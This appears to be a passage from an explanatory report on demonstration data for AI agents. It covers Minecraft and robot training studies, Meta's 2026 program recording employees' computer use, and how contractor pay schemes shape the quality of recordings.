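The two datasets differ in several ways that could help explain why the set task looks far more valuable per hour. The contractors' actions came from a log, while the video actions were inferred. The early-play videos were already part of the first round of training, so the second round only gave them more weight. House building also requires the items that the researchers counted. If the factor of 213 applies to the original 0.19, the new agent made about 40 crafting tables an hour. That is seven times as many as the contractors made in ordinary play,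 and it is little evidence of better judgment.

The ranking also changed with the next stage of training. The researchers wanted an agent that could make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, so they used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item along the way. In preliminary tests, this worked better when the agent had last trained on early-play videos rather than house-building ones. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts and a diamond one in 2.5%, compared with 57% and 12% for contractors given the same goal. An agent that started from random behavior earned almost no reward. Copying flawed play therefore gave the agent a good enough start to surpass people at making iron pickaxes, but only after reinforcement learning.

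### Broad robot data first, curated data second

Many robot developers also train first on a large, mixed collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In *π0* (2024), Physical Intelligence first trained a model on its own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot setups, combined with a public collection from 22 robots. The resulting model could do many things at a basic level. For difficult tasks such as folding laundry, the company then trained it further on curated, high-quality recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of robot models that take images and instructions as input, describes this order as typical. *A1* (2026) likewise describes training on recordings from many robots before adapting the model to one robot or task.

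The order of training matters because a small curated set has little influence if it is mixed in with the rest. Suppose operators in 10,000 hours of broad data make a certain wrong move 20% of the time, and 100 curated hours contain none. If the policy trains on everything at once, the wrong move still occurs 19.8% of the time in its training data. If it trains on the curated hours last, it can unlearn the move in the situations they cover. Elsewhere it keeps both the errors and the recoveries it learned in the first stage.

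The amount of data used in the first stage has grown quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, lists 130,000 recordings for an early model, then about 10,000 hours for π0 and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA. LingBot-VLA's developers report steady gains as the data increased from 3,000 hours upward. *π\*0.6* used tens of thousands of hours.

People can't check every recording in datasets this large, so software does some of the repair. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes cutting the robot recordings for LingBot-VA 2.0 into single actions and having a large language model write a new instruction for each, to replace missing or vague ones. Like rewriting software tasks, this can hide cases where the operator misread the request.

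Published ablations disagree about how much the broad stage helps. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) started with a narrower mixture of robot data and kept adding to it:

| First-stage data | Success on a simulated benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Narrower mixture | 77.3% |
| Plus recordings from other real robots | 73.8% |
| Plus simulated recordings | 72.1% |

Any first stage was better than none, in this test and on real robots, but the broader mixtures did worse than the narrow one. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) goes further and calls large-scale training across different robots "not essential". Its model opened a laptop in 38% of simulated attempts after training on varied tasks from the target setting, compared with 20% after broad training. For lifting a pot, the figures were 39% and 18%. The paper attributes the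 gap to low-quality samples and differences in how robots represent actions. Because the comparison changes both of these and the tasks at the same time, it can't show how much of the loss comes from poor demonstrations.

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports that the model π0.5 moved chess pieces with 60% success after training on 10,000 demonstrations, with or without a first stage of training on robot data. The researchers call this result partial because the first stage may matter more with fewer demonstrations. They released only 261 human demonstrations and used a scripted expert in simulation, so the scripted expert probably produced most of the 10,000. Broad data seems more useful when the robot must work somewhere new. The November survey reports that data from other robots and other places was important in tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes.

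Recordings of people using their own hands are another source of data for the first stage. *UniWAM* (2026) combined about 5,000 hours of robot data with a similar amount of first-person video, and success was higher than with robot data alone. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) found a similar gain, and a further gain from converting such video so that its images and actions resembled a robot's. People are already practiced at using their hands, unlike a joystick, so this video should contain fewer errors from unfamiliarity, but neither comparison was designed to test that.

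These experiments vary the source and amount of data more than the care with which people recorded it. Shi and colleagues came closer to testing care when they evened out operators' speeds. Correcting both stages gave a better score than correcting only the second, so a good second stage did not make up for uneven speeds in the first. Operators in a training center probably make fewer beginners' mistakes, since they repeat tasks on the same equipment. They may also pick up the same habits from shared instructors, and those habits would not average out across operators.

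### Meta's recordings of ordinary work

Developers of computer-use agents have no dataset comparable to 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, as saying in 2024 that no pool of really valuable agent data was "just sitting around anywhere".

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record their computer use at work with software called the Model Capability Initiative. The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and took occasional snapshots of the screen. According to an internal memo described in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, Meta's models had trouble with the ways people use computers, such as choosing from dropdown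 menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson said Meta would not use the data to assess employees' performance.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also argued that employees were better demonstrators than contractors. In audio published as a leak from a meeting on April 30 and quoted by Common Dreams (2026), Zuckerberg said that models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the people one can hire for such tasks. The comparisons of robot operators did not measure intelligence, but they found that experience with the task and the controls matters. Employees have that experience with the software they use every day, and probably know shortcuts that a contractor would not. Even a brilliant engineer may still make mistakes in software they rarely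 use, such as an expense system they open once a year.

Employees could not opt out at first. Many objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and other private material, and some feared they were training their replacements. A petition against the program had more than 1,000 signatures by May and eventually gathered more than 1,800. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported on June 2 that employees would be able to pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and that some could request exemptions.

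On June 22 a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open databases of the recordings. Meta suspended the program the same day. In WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a spokesperson said the company had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. As of September 15, 2026, the program was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company had not explained how it used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them, so the program is evidence only of what a large developer wanted, not of what an agent learns from such data.

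If Meta took only occasional snapshots under the announced design, many clicks would have had no image from just before them. The reports do not specify the interval between snapshots or whether clicks triggered them.

### How ordinary work differs from set tasks

Little published data compares recordings of ordinary work with recordings of set tasks, so most of what follows is reasoning.

Recordings of ordinary work show people's real habits, including which menus and shortcuts they prefer and how they switch between programs and deal with interruptions. A recording that runs for days may also show the consequences of a mistake. If the expense worker mistakenly files March's claim and the manager sends it back, the log contains both the error and its correction. A contractor's recording ends when the contractor declares the task finished, so the same mistake would go unnoticed.

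Recordings of ordinary work come without instructions, so they cannot contain an intent mismatch until someone writes a task description for them. A person or a program must decide where one task ends and the next begins, then guess the goal from the screen, which even people do inconsistently. The goal may also have come from a conversation or a phone call that the software never captured. Without descriptions, an agent can learn how people tend to behave but not how to do what a user asks. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent could not take requests for this reason, and adding the spoken words from the videos as an input made it only weakly steerable.

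People who know they are being recorded may also work more slowly, avoid trying things out, or keep private matters off the computer. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees worried about the recording of Gmail that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Letting employees pause the recording would have removed more data, and not at random, because people would pause it for pay, health and legal matters. An agent trained on the rest would have few examples of the tasks where mistakes are most serious. A voluntary program would miss the habits of everyone who declined.

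The Minecraft study offers weak evidence that the recording setting matters. The agent kept getting better at predicting the online players throughout training, but after seven passes through the data it got worse at predicting the contractors. The researchers suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their recordings looked different. The online players' behavior was no more natural than the contractors', since they were performing for an audience.

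Developers can also collect finished work instead of recordings. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, recounts that in January 2026 OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, with confidential details removed. Such files show what a good result looks like but not the steps that produced it, so an agent can't learn the detours or the recoveries from them.

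### What contractors gain from haste or delay

Paying workers per item rewards speed. The crowd workers who sorted Minecraft images earned one cent per image. The researchers estimated that each image would take five seconds, which works out to $7.20 an hour, but in their own trial the average was under three seconds. At that pace, a worker would earn more than $12 an hour, whether or not the labels were as good. The researchers used a qualifying test to choose workers, which checks ability but not whether people stay careful.

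Contractors can still have an incentive to rush when reviewers check the finished work. Suppose a program pays $1 for each accepted recording of a software task. A careful contractor needs six minutes per recording and earns $10 an hour. A hasty one needs three minutes, has a fifth of the recordings rejected and still earns $16 an hour. Careful work pays better only if reviewers reject more than half of the hasty recordings, and they can reject only those whose errors they notice. DigiData's reviewers faced scoring penalties for wrong verdicts, which gave them some incentive to be careful too.

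Demonstrators paid by the hour have no incentive to rush, but hourly pay also gives them no reason to avoid idle time, which harms the data too. The Minecraft researchers set a 10-minute target for the house-building task and used a timer to end each recording after 20 minutes. Rewarding people for measured activity instead would encourage needless clicks and mouse movements. Merging raw events would hide the extra movements but not the clicks.

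Contractors paid per recording could also let an AI agent do the task and submit the result as their own. Such a recording might look tidier than a person's and pass review more easily. The next agent would learn the previous one's habits from it, and it would lack the rare human workflows the developer was paying for. It could still be useful, since Bu and colleagues got better results from agents' mistakes than from people's, but they knew which recordings came from agents.

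These are predictions based on the incentives, and the size of each effect is unknown. To measure it, a developer could randomly assign contractors to different pay schemes, give them the same tasks and software, and train a separate copy of the same model on an equal number of recordings from each group. Interviews with contractors and leaked work rules can show that people rush or cheat, but only such a comparison would show whether this makes the trained agent worse.
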